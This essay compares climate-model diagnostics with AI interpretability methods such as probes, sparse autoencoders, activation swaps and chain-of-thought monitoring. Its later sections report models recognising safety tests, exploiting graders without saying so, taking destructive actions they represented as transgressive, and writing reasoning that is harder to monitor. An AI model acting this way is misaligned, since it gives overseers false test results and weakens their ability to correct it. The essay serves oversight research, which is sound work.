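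The last step is to trace any mismatch to a parameterization. A threshold in the wrong place suggests a problem in the formula for how much surrounding air the storm clouds draw in, but other parts of the storm scheme can also shift it, so developers have to test the possible causes. At a European forecasting centre, for example, modellers made the amount of air drawn in depend on relative humidity, and the simulated oscillation improved markedly. They could not tell why from standard scores, so they used process diagnostics to find out.

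Until that last step, the evaluators don't have to look at the model's code. They calculate everything from saved output and compare it with observations. AI researchers would call this a black-box method, because it uses only inputs and outputs. The boundary between outputs and internal states is less sharp in a climate model than in a neural network. For example, the humidity at a height of 3 km is both an output and a number that the model uses to calculate its next time step.

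### What correlations across models can miss

A correlation across models helps explain why the models differ, but it can miss an error they share. Maloney and colleagues give an example from the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north near the surface and returns colder water at depth. The heat it transports depends on how much water moves and on the temperature difference between the two flows.

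In 20 CMIP5 simulations, models that moved more water transported more heat, while their temperature differences had no significant relation to the heat transported. But the models on average transported too little heat, mainly because the temperature difference was too small in most of them. Someone who relied on the correlation would have tried to correct the amount of water instead of the temperature difference.

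Simulating one process well also doesn't guarantee that a model will simulate its effects well. The Madden–Julian oscillation affects weather over the North Pacific and North America, but some models with a good oscillation simulate these distant effects poorly. Among such models, the effects were worse when the Pacific jet stream had the wrong length, with a correlation of −0.7. Forecasting storms in California therefore requires a model that simulates both the oscillation and the jet stream well.

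### When a better oscillation makes a worse climate

Modellers who improve a model's simulation of the oscillation often make its average climate worse. Kim, Sobel and colleagues (2011), in *A systematic relationship between intraseasonal variability and mean state bias*, divided atmospheric models into those with strong and weak fluctuations of this kind. Average rainfall patterns were similar within each group but differed significantly between the two. For instance, the models with strong fluctuations produced too much rain over the south Asian summer monsoon region.

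A change that makes storms more sensitive to dry air may be physically justified and still worsen the model's maps of average rainfall, which many users care about. Centres preparing models for climate assessments have tended to see such changes as undesirable, which may be one reason simulations of the oscillation improved slowly.

The trade-off may mean, as Maloney and colleagues suspect, that the improvement happened for the wrong reasons. Alternatively, the old average may have been right only because the insensitive storms offset some other error, as the missing mountain drag did in the Met Office model. We cannot tell from the worse average which explanation is correct. A diagnostic of how storms respond to humidity can help, because it tests the part the modellers changed.

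### A faulty rain formula

Researchers have used satellites to trace one mismatch, involving warm rain, most of the way to a formula. Warm rain forms in clouds without ice when small droplets collide and merge. A radar in orbit measures how strongly different depths of a cloud reflect its signal, which indicates whether drizzle or rain has formed. Another satellite instrument estimates the size of the droplets near the cloud's top.

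Maloney and colleagues present observations in which clouds with small droplets mostly do not rain, and rain becomes more common as the droplets get larger. Several climate models produced rain too efficiently even when the droplets were small. Researchers traced this error to autoconversion, the formula that sets how quickly cloud droplets turn into raindrops.

Correcting the formula tended to make aerosol cooling too strong for the model to match the observed warming of the twentieth century. Aerosols make cloud droplets smaller, so they have a stronger effect on clouds if small droplets are slower to turn into rain. The fault found with the satellite data was real, but other faults in the model had apparently been compensating for it.

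### El Niño in nine steps

El Niño is a surface warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that returns every few years. It involves both the ocean and the atmosphere, so a model can get its size right through several combinations of errors. In *Testing and improving ENSO models by process using transfer functions*, MacMynowski and Tziperman (2010) noted that the average interval between events ranged from 2 to 10 years in the leading models of the time, and that it was often unclear which parameters to change.

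Linz, Tziperman and MacMartin (2014), in *Process-based analysis of climate model ENSO simulations*, divided the El Niño cycle into nine processes and examined them in five models. They took the processes from a theory in which warm surface water in the eastern Pacific weakens the usual easterly winds. This deepens the thermocline, the boundary between warm upper water and cold deep water, in the east, so the water that wells up there is warmer and the surface warms further. The change in the winds also drives warm water away from the equator. The thermocline then gradually becomes shallower across the whole equatorial Pacific, colder water reaches the surface, and the warming ends.

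Each of the nine processes has an input and an output, such as the wind and the resulting slope of the thermocline. Linz and colleagues calculated a transfer function for each:

$$H(f) = \frac{\langle \tilde{x}^{*}(f)\,\tilde{y}(f)\rangle}{\langle \tilde{x}^{*}(f)\,\tilde{x}(f)\rangle}$$

Here *x̃* and *ỹ* are the Fourier transforms of the input and output, which separate slow fluctuations from fast ones. The asterisk marks a complex conjugate, and the angle brackets mean an average over many segments of the record. The size of *H* at a frequency *f* is the gain, which is how strongly the output responds at that frequency. Its angle indicates whether the input or the output changes first. An ordinary correlation combines all frequencies and can miss a relation that holds only at some of them.

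Two versions of a GFDL model contained cancelling errors. In the older version, a given surface warming had a weaker effect on the winds that drive water away from the equator, but a given change in those winds moved more water. The gains of successive steps (the response per unit of input) multiply, so a version with gains of 0.5 and 2 (invented numbers) would have the same overall response as one with gains of 1 and 1. Linz and colleagues calculated the whole response, from surface temperature to the movement of water, and found it nearly identical in the two versions, so a test of that response alone would not have distinguished them.

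At least one version must be wrong about the individual steps, but Linz and colleagues could not tell which, because measurements of currents below the surface were too sparse to provide the real transfer functions. This is an important limit on process diagnostics. Comparing models can reveal a fault, but finding out which model has it requires observations of the right quantity.

Where observations existed, they sometimes disagreed with all the models. Linz and colleagues compared surface temperature in the eastern Pacific with the temperature near the thermocline. For fluctuations lasting more than two years, the surface lagged the deeper water by about 20 degrees of a cycle in four of the five models, but led it by about 50 degrees in data from moored buoys. On a three-year cycle, that is a lag of two months in those models and a lead of five months in the ocean.

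The observed lead makes physical sense, because surface temperature can alter the winds, which then move the thermocline. But the evidence is far from conclusive. The buoy record covered only about 20 years, or fewer than seven three-year cycles, whereas the simulations ran for 300 to 1,000 years. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement among models as proof that they have a process right.

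### Cloud feedbacks against expert benchmarks

Cloud feedbacks are harder to test because they describe how clouds respond to long-term warming, most of which has not happened yet. *Evaluating Climate Models' Cloud Feedbacks Against Expert Judgment* (Zelinka, Klein and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 models from CMIP5 and CMIP6 with benchmarks for six parts of the total feedback. A group of experts had derived these benchmarks from observations, theory and detailed simulations of clouds.

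Zelinka and colleagues measured the cloud feedbacks in simulations where the carbon dioxide in the air suddenly quadruples. Extra code in each model converted its clouds into what a satellite would see, sorted into 49 types by height and thickness. They multiplied the change in each type by its known effect on radiation, then calculated how the result changed per degree of global warming. A feedback is positive if it amplifies warming.

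The results for two of the models show why it helps to separate the parts:

| Cloud feedback (W/m² per °C) | Expert benchmark | CNRM-ESM2-1 | GFDL-CM4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of high clouds | 0.20 ± 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Low clouds over tropical oceans | 0.25 ± 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Anvils, the spreading tops of tropical storms | −0.20 ± 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Amount of cloud over land | 0.08 ± 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
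| Amount of low cloud over mid-latitude oceans | 0.12 ± 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Thickness of low clouds at high latitudes | 0.00 ± 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Parts with no benchmark | – | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **Total** | 0.45 ± 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Root-mean-square error over the six parts | – | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding. The French model, CNRM-ESM2-1, matches the experts' central total exactly, but its feedback from low clouds over tropical oceans is 0.21 too low and its feedback from anvils is 0.22 too high. The American model, GFDL-CM4, is further from the experts' central total but much closer on the individual parts. It was one of only three models with all six parts inside the experts' likely ranges.

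Zelinka and colleagues included every model that had the necessary output, so their results give a rough idea of how common such cancellation is. They found it in two models, both from the same French centre. Most models with a moderate total cloud feedback also had moderate components, and models with a very large or small total tended to have several components that erred in the same direction.

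They also tested whether models with more realistic present-day clouds have more realistic feedbacks, as many modellers assume. They scored each model's clouds against satellite observations, giving more weight to errors that affect radiation more. The average cloud error fell by about a fifth, from 1.19 in CMIP5 to 0.96 in CMIP6, while the average feedback error stayed at 0.11. Across the models, the two errors were only weakly correlated, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The two French models had the most realistic present-day clouds but some of the largest feedback errors.

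Models with better present-day clouds tended to have stronger feedbacks, but Zelinka and colleagues leave open why. They suggest that realistic present-day clouds are not sufficient for realistic feedbacks but may be necessary, because the models with the worst clouds all simulated feedbacks poorly. The evidence that they are necessary is thin, since it rests on four models, three of which belong to the same Japanese family, MIROC.

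Climate models contributed to three of the six benchmarks, so the benchmarks are not fully independent of the models they test. Later observational studies also support a somewhat smaller feedback from low clouds over tropical oceans than the experts chose. A model with good cloud feedbacks can still have an unrealistic climate sensitivity. CNRM-ESM2-1, for example, had a sensitivity of 4.8°C, above the experts' very likely range, because other feedbacks added to the warming.

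### Replacing one component with observations

Gleckler, Randall and colleagues (1995), in *Cloud-radiative effects on implied oceanic energy transports*, traced the misdirected ocean heat described earlier to clouds by studying 15 atmospheric models with prescribed sea surface temperatures. These models did not simulate ocean currents, but the heat entering and leaving the sea surface implied how much heat the ocean would have to carry. If the ocean stores no heat on average, the northward transport across a latitude *φ* must equal the heat entering the ocean everywhere to the south:

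$$T(\phi) = \int_{\text{south of }\phi} F\,dA$$

where *F* is the net heat flux into the sea and *dA* is a small piece of ocean area. Suppose the real ocean south of 30°S loses one unit of heat to the air. One unit must then flow south across 30°S to replace it. If a model's clouds let in 1.5 units too much sunlight, the same part of the ocean gains half a unit, which has to flow north.

Adding up the surface heat fluxes revealed this kind of error in many of the models. Comparing the fluxes directly with observations could not reveal it, because they were generally within the observations' large uncertainties.

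Substituting observed cloud effects reversed the implied transport, so cloud errors were large enough to explain its original direction. The substitution did not show that the rest of the models was right. A later analysis of newer models found that the implied transport was also very sensitive to errors in the heat lost through evaporation. Gleckler and colleagues also did not rerun the models with better clouds, which would have changed the winds, temperatures and evaporation too.

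### The CESM2 model and the ice age

Finding a fault in a working model takes more effort than replacing a term in a calculation. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, the philosopher O'Loughlin describes how scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) gave their model new data on emissions of greenhouse gases and aerosols, and its surface temperatures came out too high. They ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations before concluding that the main cause was the part of the model that simulates clouds, which depends on the aerosols in the air.

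NCAR's model CESM2 had a fault that was not obvious from its simulation of the recent past. Its climate sensitivity was above 5°C, higher than in the previous version. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues used it to simulate the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. The simulated planet was more than 11°C colder than before industrialisation. Estimates from sediments, ice and other natural records suggest that the real cooling was about half that.

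The ice-age test showed that the model responded too strongly, but not why. To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues tried different versions of the cloud formulas in the atmospheric model. They traced the excess cooling to the new formulas for cloud microphysics (the behaviour of droplets and ice crystals) and ice formation. The problems included an inappropriate cap on the number of ice crystals and time steps that were too long for the microphysics calculations.

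The cap left too little ice in some clouds. As a cloud warms, liquid droplets replace its ice and reflect more sunlight, which offsets part of the warming. This offset is weaker when a cloud has little ice to lose, so the model's climate sensitivity rises. Removing the cap and shortening the time steps eliminated most of the excess ice-age cooling and lowered the climate sensitivity to about 4°C. The revised model still simulated twentieth-century warming well.

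This is stronger evidence than a good score on the ice age alone, because the cap was hard to justify physically and the swaps showed that it affected the result. However, the revised model's match with the ice age is no longer an independent test, since that climate guided the revision. Zhu and colleagues also had the advantage that they could compare the new cloud formulas with older ones in the same model.

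### Varying parameters within one model

Swapping whole formulas is laborious, and sometimes no alternative exists. Modellers can instead build a perturbed-parameter ensemble, a set of runs of one model in which uncertain parameters take different values within plausible ranges. Everything else stays the same, so differences between the runs must come from those parameters or from chance. With enough runs, modellers can estimate how each parameter affects each output.

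Suppose that varying a droplet-size parameter across its plausible range changes the amount of sunlight reflected by present-day clouds by 4 W/m² but barely affects the cloud feedback. Suppose also that varying a mixing parameter changes the reflected sunlight by only 0.5 W/m² but changes the feedback by 0.3 W/m² per °C. Modellers could then learn a lot about droplet size from observations of today's clouds, but little about mixing, which matters more for the projection.

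Something like this seems to happen in a UK model. Zelinka and colleagues cite an experiment by Tsushima and colleagues (2020), in which the parameters that caused most of the variation in present-day clouds outside the tropics were different from those that caused most of the variation in the cloud feedback. This may help explain why better present-day clouds did not reliably bring better feedbacks in the 19 models.

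A perturbed-parameter ensemble varies the numbers in a model's formulas but usually not the formulas themselves, so it may not reveal errors caused by a wrong or missing formula. If a model has no formula for the drag from small mountains, changing its existing parameters will not add one. Some parameter settings may hide the omission by introducing an error that offsets it.

### Simpler and finer models

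Modellers can also isolate a process by running a hierarchy of models, from simple to complex. At one level, they prescribe the sea surface temperature and simulate only the atmosphere and land. At a simpler level, they use an aquaplanet, an imaginary planet covered entirely by ocean. If a fault persists without land or mountains, they can rule out a large part of the code as its cause.

Simplified simulations work well when they retain the process being studied. Zelinka and colleagues repeated their analysis with the kind of quick atmospheric simulation that Mauritsen and Roeckner used, with the sea 4°C warmer, and their main conclusions did not change. Developers could therefore use such runs to check individual cloud feedbacks before they finish a model.

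Errors can be hard to explain even in a simpler model. O'Loughlin discusses a criticism by the philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg that participants in the Aqua-Planet Experiment postponed their search for the causes of differences between models. Prescribing the sea temperature can also hide a problem, because that temperature strongly controls where storms form. A model might put rain in roughly the right place when the sea temperature is prescribed, but in the wrong place when the model also simulates the ocean.

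Modellers can also switch off one mechanism in an otherwise complete model. In one set of experiments on the Madden–Julian oscillation, the oscillation weakened when clouds could no longer affect radiation, and strengthened when winds could no longer affect evaporation. The researchers did not conclude that evaporation weakens the real oscillation, because the timing of the winds, evaporation and storms in the model differed significantly from observations. The experiments showed what evaporation did in the model, but the researchers needed observations to judge whether it did the same in the atmosphere.

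Models with finer resolution can supply a standard where observations are scarce. A large-eddy simulation covers a small area in enough detail to calculate many of the air movements that a climate model must parameterize. Such simulations helped set the expert benchmark for the feedback from low clouds over tropical oceans. The average feedback from these clouds in the 19 climate models was 0.12 W/m² per °C, about half the benchmark of 0.25.

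### From diagnosis to repair

A process diagnostic may contain more information than a simple performance score and still not show a developer what to change. Neelin, Krasting and colleagues (2023), in *Process-Oriented Diagnostics*, acknowledge that going from a relation among variables to a specific revision of the model can be a substantial step. Neale and Hannay (2014), of NCAR, describe the same difficulty in connecting the quality of the simulated Madden–Julian oscillation to the parameterizations, which are the main things developers can change.

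Some obstacles are organisational. By the time outside scientists had analysed the CMIP5 models, modelling centres were already working on their successors, so the findings were becoming less useful. The NOAA task force that Maloney and colleagues describe therefore gave outside scientists access to models still under development at GFDL and NCAR. It also put the diagnostics into shared software so that developers could run the same tests on each new version. Neelin and colleagues note that scientists need freedom to invent new diagnostics, but modelling centres benefit most from diagnostics that follow common standards and meet their immediate needs.

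Neelin and colleagues recommend including staff from the modelling centres in the groups that design diagnostics, so that developers can give feedback while they revise the model. They also suggest combining diagnostics with detailed process models and perturbed-parameter ensembles. For example, a developer could calculate the humidity diagnostic for every run in an ensemble and see which parameters bring it closer to the observations. If no parameter does so within its plausible range, the developer has reason to suspect the formula itself.

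## Reading and altering the internals of AI models

AI researchers can inspect and change the parts of a neural network much as climate modellers do with their code, and usually faster. A researcher with a copy of a language model can record its activations while it answers a question, overwrite one, and see the new answer within seconds. Methods that alter an internal state and measure the effect provide the strongest evidence, while those that relate the output to the input provide the weakest.

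### Input attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe two approaches, one of which is to change the input. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the network on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among the members of a team. For each part of the input, SHAP calculates how much the output changes when that part is added to each possible combination of the other parts, then averages the changes.

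The other approach calculates the gradient of the network's output, which is how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Researchers often display the result as a heatmap and call it a saliency map.

These methods can disagree even when all of them work as designed. Imagine a spam filter that looks for the words "prize" and "winner", with the score

$$y = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

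where each *x* is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. An email containing both words scores 1. The gradient is zero for both words, because a slight change in either leaves the score at 1. SHAP gives each word 0.5, because whichever word joins first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other then adds nothing. So neither word matters according to the saliency map, while according to SHAP the two words account for the whole score. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions.

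O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues (2022), in which 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. In an online study by the same team, 86 per cent of responses indicated that people either settled such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

An attribution is evidence of which inputs a network's output depends on. In 2021, Labe and Barnes found that their network relied heavily on data from the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia. Like the temperature maps described earlier, this doesn't show how the network reached its answer. Some attribution methods, including one that multiplies each input by its gradient, have done well in tests where the right attribution was known in advance. On an ordinary network nobody knows the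 right attribution, so a user can't tell whether the method has found it.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict something about the network's input. A linear probe for a yes-or-no question calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The product *w·h* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to examples with known answers, leaving the network unchanged.

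Suppose a probe uses two activations to estimate the probability *p* that a prompt comes from a safety test, with *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5. A prompt with activations of 2 and 1 gives a total of 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so *p* is about 0.82. Another with activations of 0.5 and 1 gives a total of −0.75, so *p* is about 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the first prompt as a test and the second as real use.

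Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Researchers tested, for example, whether they could recover a word's grammatical category or the length of a sentence from the activations in one layer. If a probe is accurate on examples it was not fitted to, the layer contains the information in a form that a simple formula can extract. The network may still not use the information. For example, sentence length might be present in every layer without ever affecting an answer.

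A probe can also detect the wrong thing. If all the test prompts in the example were multiple-choice questions and all the real ones were not, the probe could score 100 per cent by detecting the format. Sometimes the probe learns the task itself, and researchers wrongly credit the network. To check for this, they can give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe gets 95 per cent on real grammatical categories and 90 per cent on arbitrary ones, most of its success may come from memorising words.

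Unlike most internal measurements, a probe has known correct answers, because its labels describe the input. A researcher knows, for example, which prompts came from a test. Labels for something like an intention to deceive are much harder to get. Researchers usually have to stage examples of deception, train the probe on those and hope that it also works on unstaged deception.

### Sparse autoencoders

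A probe can find only what researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for concepts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. With *h* again as the activations, it calculates

$$f=\max(0,\,W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

where *f* is the list of feature values and *ĥ* is an attempt to reconstruct *h* from them. Researchers choose more features than there are activations, and train the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

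$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at high values. Researchers then name each feature, for example "security bypass", after reading the texts on which it is most active.

For example, suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, which stand for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct the activations perfectly with values of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with a value of 5 on the third alone. The penalty makes training favour the second option because its values total 5 rather than 7. But the network being studied might use the two activations separately in its later layers. The preference for one feature comes from the researchers' penalty, and the activations alone can't show whether it matches how the network works.

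By mid-2024, researchers had extracted features from models with billions of weights. Barez and colleagues list several recurring problems. Some features never activate, and others duplicate one another. One concept may be split across several features, or a general feature may fail to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values can produce different features.

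The features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature linked to refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. In this respect, a sparse autoencoder differs from the satellites that climate evaluators use. Satellite radar can also have errors, but it doesn't need retraining for each climate model. An autoencoder is itself a trained model, and it can fail on unfamiliar data when a tester needs to know how the main model behaves on that data.

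Features can still lead to findings that people can check in other ways. Schut and colleagues (2025) used directions in a network's activations to find chess concepts that were new to human players, and then taught the players those concepts. This is strong evidence that the concepts were real, because it did not depend on how the researchers interpreted the activations.

### Ablation and swapping

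To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information. The simplest way is ablation, which removes a unit, a feature or a larger part and measures how the output changes. Researchers usually "remove" a part by fixing its value. Fixing it at zero can mislead them, because if a unit normally takes values between 4 and 6, a zero puts the network in a state it never enters by itself. A wrong answer may then result from the odd value rather than the lost information. Setting the unit to its average of 5 is often a fairer test.

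Ablation can also miss a part that matters. If a network contained two units that worked like the two words in the spam filter, removing either one alone would leave the score unchanged, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither unit mattered.

Swapping replaces an internal state with the state that the same network produces on another input. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" (A) and "The capital of Italy is" (B), and let *d* be the network's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Researchers run the network on both prompts and record an internal state *h* in each run. Then they run A again, but insert the state from B:

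$$d_{A\leftarrow B}=g\big(h(B),\,A\big),\qquad E=\frac{d_{A\leftarrow B}-d_A}{d_B-d_A}$$

The function *g* stands for the rest of the network, which still receives prompt A by other routes. *E* is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the swap transfers. It is 0 if the swap has no effect and 1 if the network now answers as it would for Italy.

In the simplest possible case, *d* is just the sum of two internal numbers:

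| Run | First number | Second number | *d* | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Italy | −3 | −1 | −4 | – |
| France, with the first number from Italy | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0.75 |
| France, with the second number from Italy | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.25 |

Swapping the first number changes the preferred answer from Paris to Rome. The change in *d* is −6 out of a possible −8, so *E* is 0.75. The two effects add up to 1 here because the network only adds. In a real network the parts interact, so their separate effects often add up to more or less than 1.

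A swap is better evidence than a probe because it shows that the state affects the answer. It also avoids artificial values such as zero. But its result depends on the pair of prompts. If the prompts also differed in length or tone, the swapped state might carry those differences along with the country. Even without such differences, a result for France and Italy doesn't establish that the same state matters for Peru and Chile.

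Researchers also steer models by adding a chosen direction to the activations to strengthen or weaken some behaviour. Lee and colleagues describe two problems with this besides the inconsistent effects mentioned earlier. Altering one feature often changes several behaviours at once, so its role remains unclear. Several different features can also appear to control the same behaviour, and there is no principled way to decide which is the real mechanism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which instructing or retraining a model often controlled it better than steering did. An explanation of a model's internals can be correct without providing the best control, but the result weakens the case for seeking explanations in order to control models.

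The swap resembles the calculation in which Gleckler and colleagues replaced simulated cloud effects with satellite observations, except that its replacement values come from the same network rather than from nature. It can therefore show what an internal state does, but not whether that state is correct.

AI researchers can supply an independent value for an internal state if they design the network to allow this. Lee and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that experts have chosen and then base their answer on them. A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might first predict whether there are bone spurs. A doctor can look at the X-ray and correct that intermediate value. In work by Koh and colleagues (2020), such corrections significantly improved the model's predictions. But experts have to define the concepts for each task, and it is hard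 to see who could do so for a general-purpose language model.

### Written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitoring this text requires no access to activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors included researchers from the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, described such monitoring as an unusual but imperfect and fragile opportunity to search ordinary language for signs that a model intends to misbehave. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

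As evidence, written reasoning is more like a climate process diagnostic than a probe, because a monitor compares the text with other outputs, such as the commands the model runs.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects the model's internal computation, from monitorable reasoning, which an observer can use to tell what the model is doing. If a model writes that it will delete a failing test and then deletes it, a monitor could catch this even if the written reasoning left out most of the computation. Conversely, an accurate account might be so long or obscure that the monitor would miss the important line.

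*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out, in sequence, five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The last can fail if, for instance, the monitor is too weak or colludes with the model. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time. In practice one fault can affect several conditions, so under the framework, evaluators should look for the earliest condition that has failed.

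Evidence from 2026 suggests that written reasoning is becoming less reliable. In March, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By September, it had released GPT-6 Astra, and the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* reported that monitoring was substantially less effective on Astra's reasoning than on its predecessor's. Astra could do more without writing any reasoning, and it had more control over the reasoning it did write. OpenAI attributed the decline to greater capability and denied that it came from architectural changes or from training that directly targeted the reasoning.

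OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined these two abilities separately. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing anything down can also plan something harmful that way. A model that can shape its written reasoning on request, for example by leaving out a topic, may be able to hide a plan from a monitor. OpenAI found that models get better at reasoning without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture have the same effect, whether or not they explain Astra. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

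OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could hide its plans might never do so. OpenAI still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in December. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May, the institute had published a report on how the properties that oversight depends on were likely to weaken, and it then tracked those properties in its tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them were weakening, some faster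 than the institute had expected. These findings are more convincing because the institute had stated its expectation beforehand.

If people can rely less on what models write, evidence from activations becomes more important, but not more accurate.

### Internal evidence in published safety assessments

The most detailed published use of internal evidence has come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 safety audit of Claude as an example of the company analysing activations for a practical purpose. AI companies often publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the subjects of its alignment assessment, which tests whether the model behaves as intended.

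In April 2026, Anthropic gave white-box analysis its own part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, then used gradients to estimate which features had most influence on the output. The named features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Gradients can screen many features with little compute, but they predict the effect of a small change, so researchers still have to remove a feature to learn the effect of removing it entirely.

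Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic's researchers looked in the model's activations for signs that it had recognised a test without saying so. They then suppressed those representations to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

Such an experiment needs a control, because suppressing any direction in the network can change the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of test runs, and in 6 per cent once researchers suppress its representation of being tested. If suppressing an arbitrary direction of the same size raises the rate to 5 per cent, most of the increase comes from disturbing the network, not from the model failing to recognise the test. If suppressing the representation doesn't change the rate, recognising the test might have no effect on behaviour, or the researchers might have suppressed the wrong representation.

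Internal evidence can also help explain misconduct that behavioural tests have already found. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. "Aware" here means that the model's activations represented the actions as crossing a line, which need not imply consciousness.

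If that reading is right, it affects the choice of remedy. A model that lacks the information that an action is forbidden might need clearer instructions, but a model that represents the rule and breaks it anyway needs something else. The reading is weakest in how it labels the internal state, since a feature called "transgression" might be active simply because the instructions mention something forbidden. To rule this out, researchers could keep the prohibition in the instructions and compare runs in which the model obeys with runs in which it does not.

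### Models that recognise tests

A safety test is meant to show how a model will behave in real use. If the model can distinguish the test from real use, it may behave well only during the test. Climate modellers don't have this problem, because a climate model runs the same equations whether or not anyone compares its output with satellite data.

The system cards from 2026 leave little doubt that current models often recognise tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest, and Anthropic responded by continuing to monitor the trend.

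A related concern is that a model aware of being graded during training might learn to please the grader instead of doing the task. Digital Applied (2026), in a commentary on the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that in coding exercises with a high risk of exploiting the grader, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, with 6 per cent classed as actively exploitative. The models almost never mentioned this awareness, so someone who read only their reasoning would have missed nearly all of these episodes. It affected how the models presented their work, for instance by adding hedges and displays of openness, but not the code itself.

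Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a broader measure, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from a set of automated behavioural tests, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant the internal readouts showed no sign of the state in question. Scores from 2 to 5 meant weak evidence of the state, or a state unconnected to anything the model did. Scores of 6 or more meant the readouts connected the state to a concrete choice or action.

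| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 43 per cent is the share of tests in which the judge connected Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. That choice could have been as minor as a more cautious phrase, so the figure does not mean that the model hid bad behaviour in all of these tests. It also excludes any tests that the model may have recognised without the judge connecting that awareness to a choice. The rise from 36 to 43 per cent shows a change in the models only if the tests, the readouts and the judge stayed comparable.

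The main complaint in cheema's article is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. This seems fair. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of its tests. If awareness has no effect, that is a reasonable estimate for similar real tasks. If the model recognises 43 per cent of its tests and behaves well in all of those, the misbehaviour all falls in the other 57 per cent, where the rate is 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8 per cent. That might be tolerable, but a model that recognised 95 per cent of its tests would have a rate of 20 per cent on the rest. A reader needs both the share of tests recognised and the effect on behaviour to know how far to adjust the published results.

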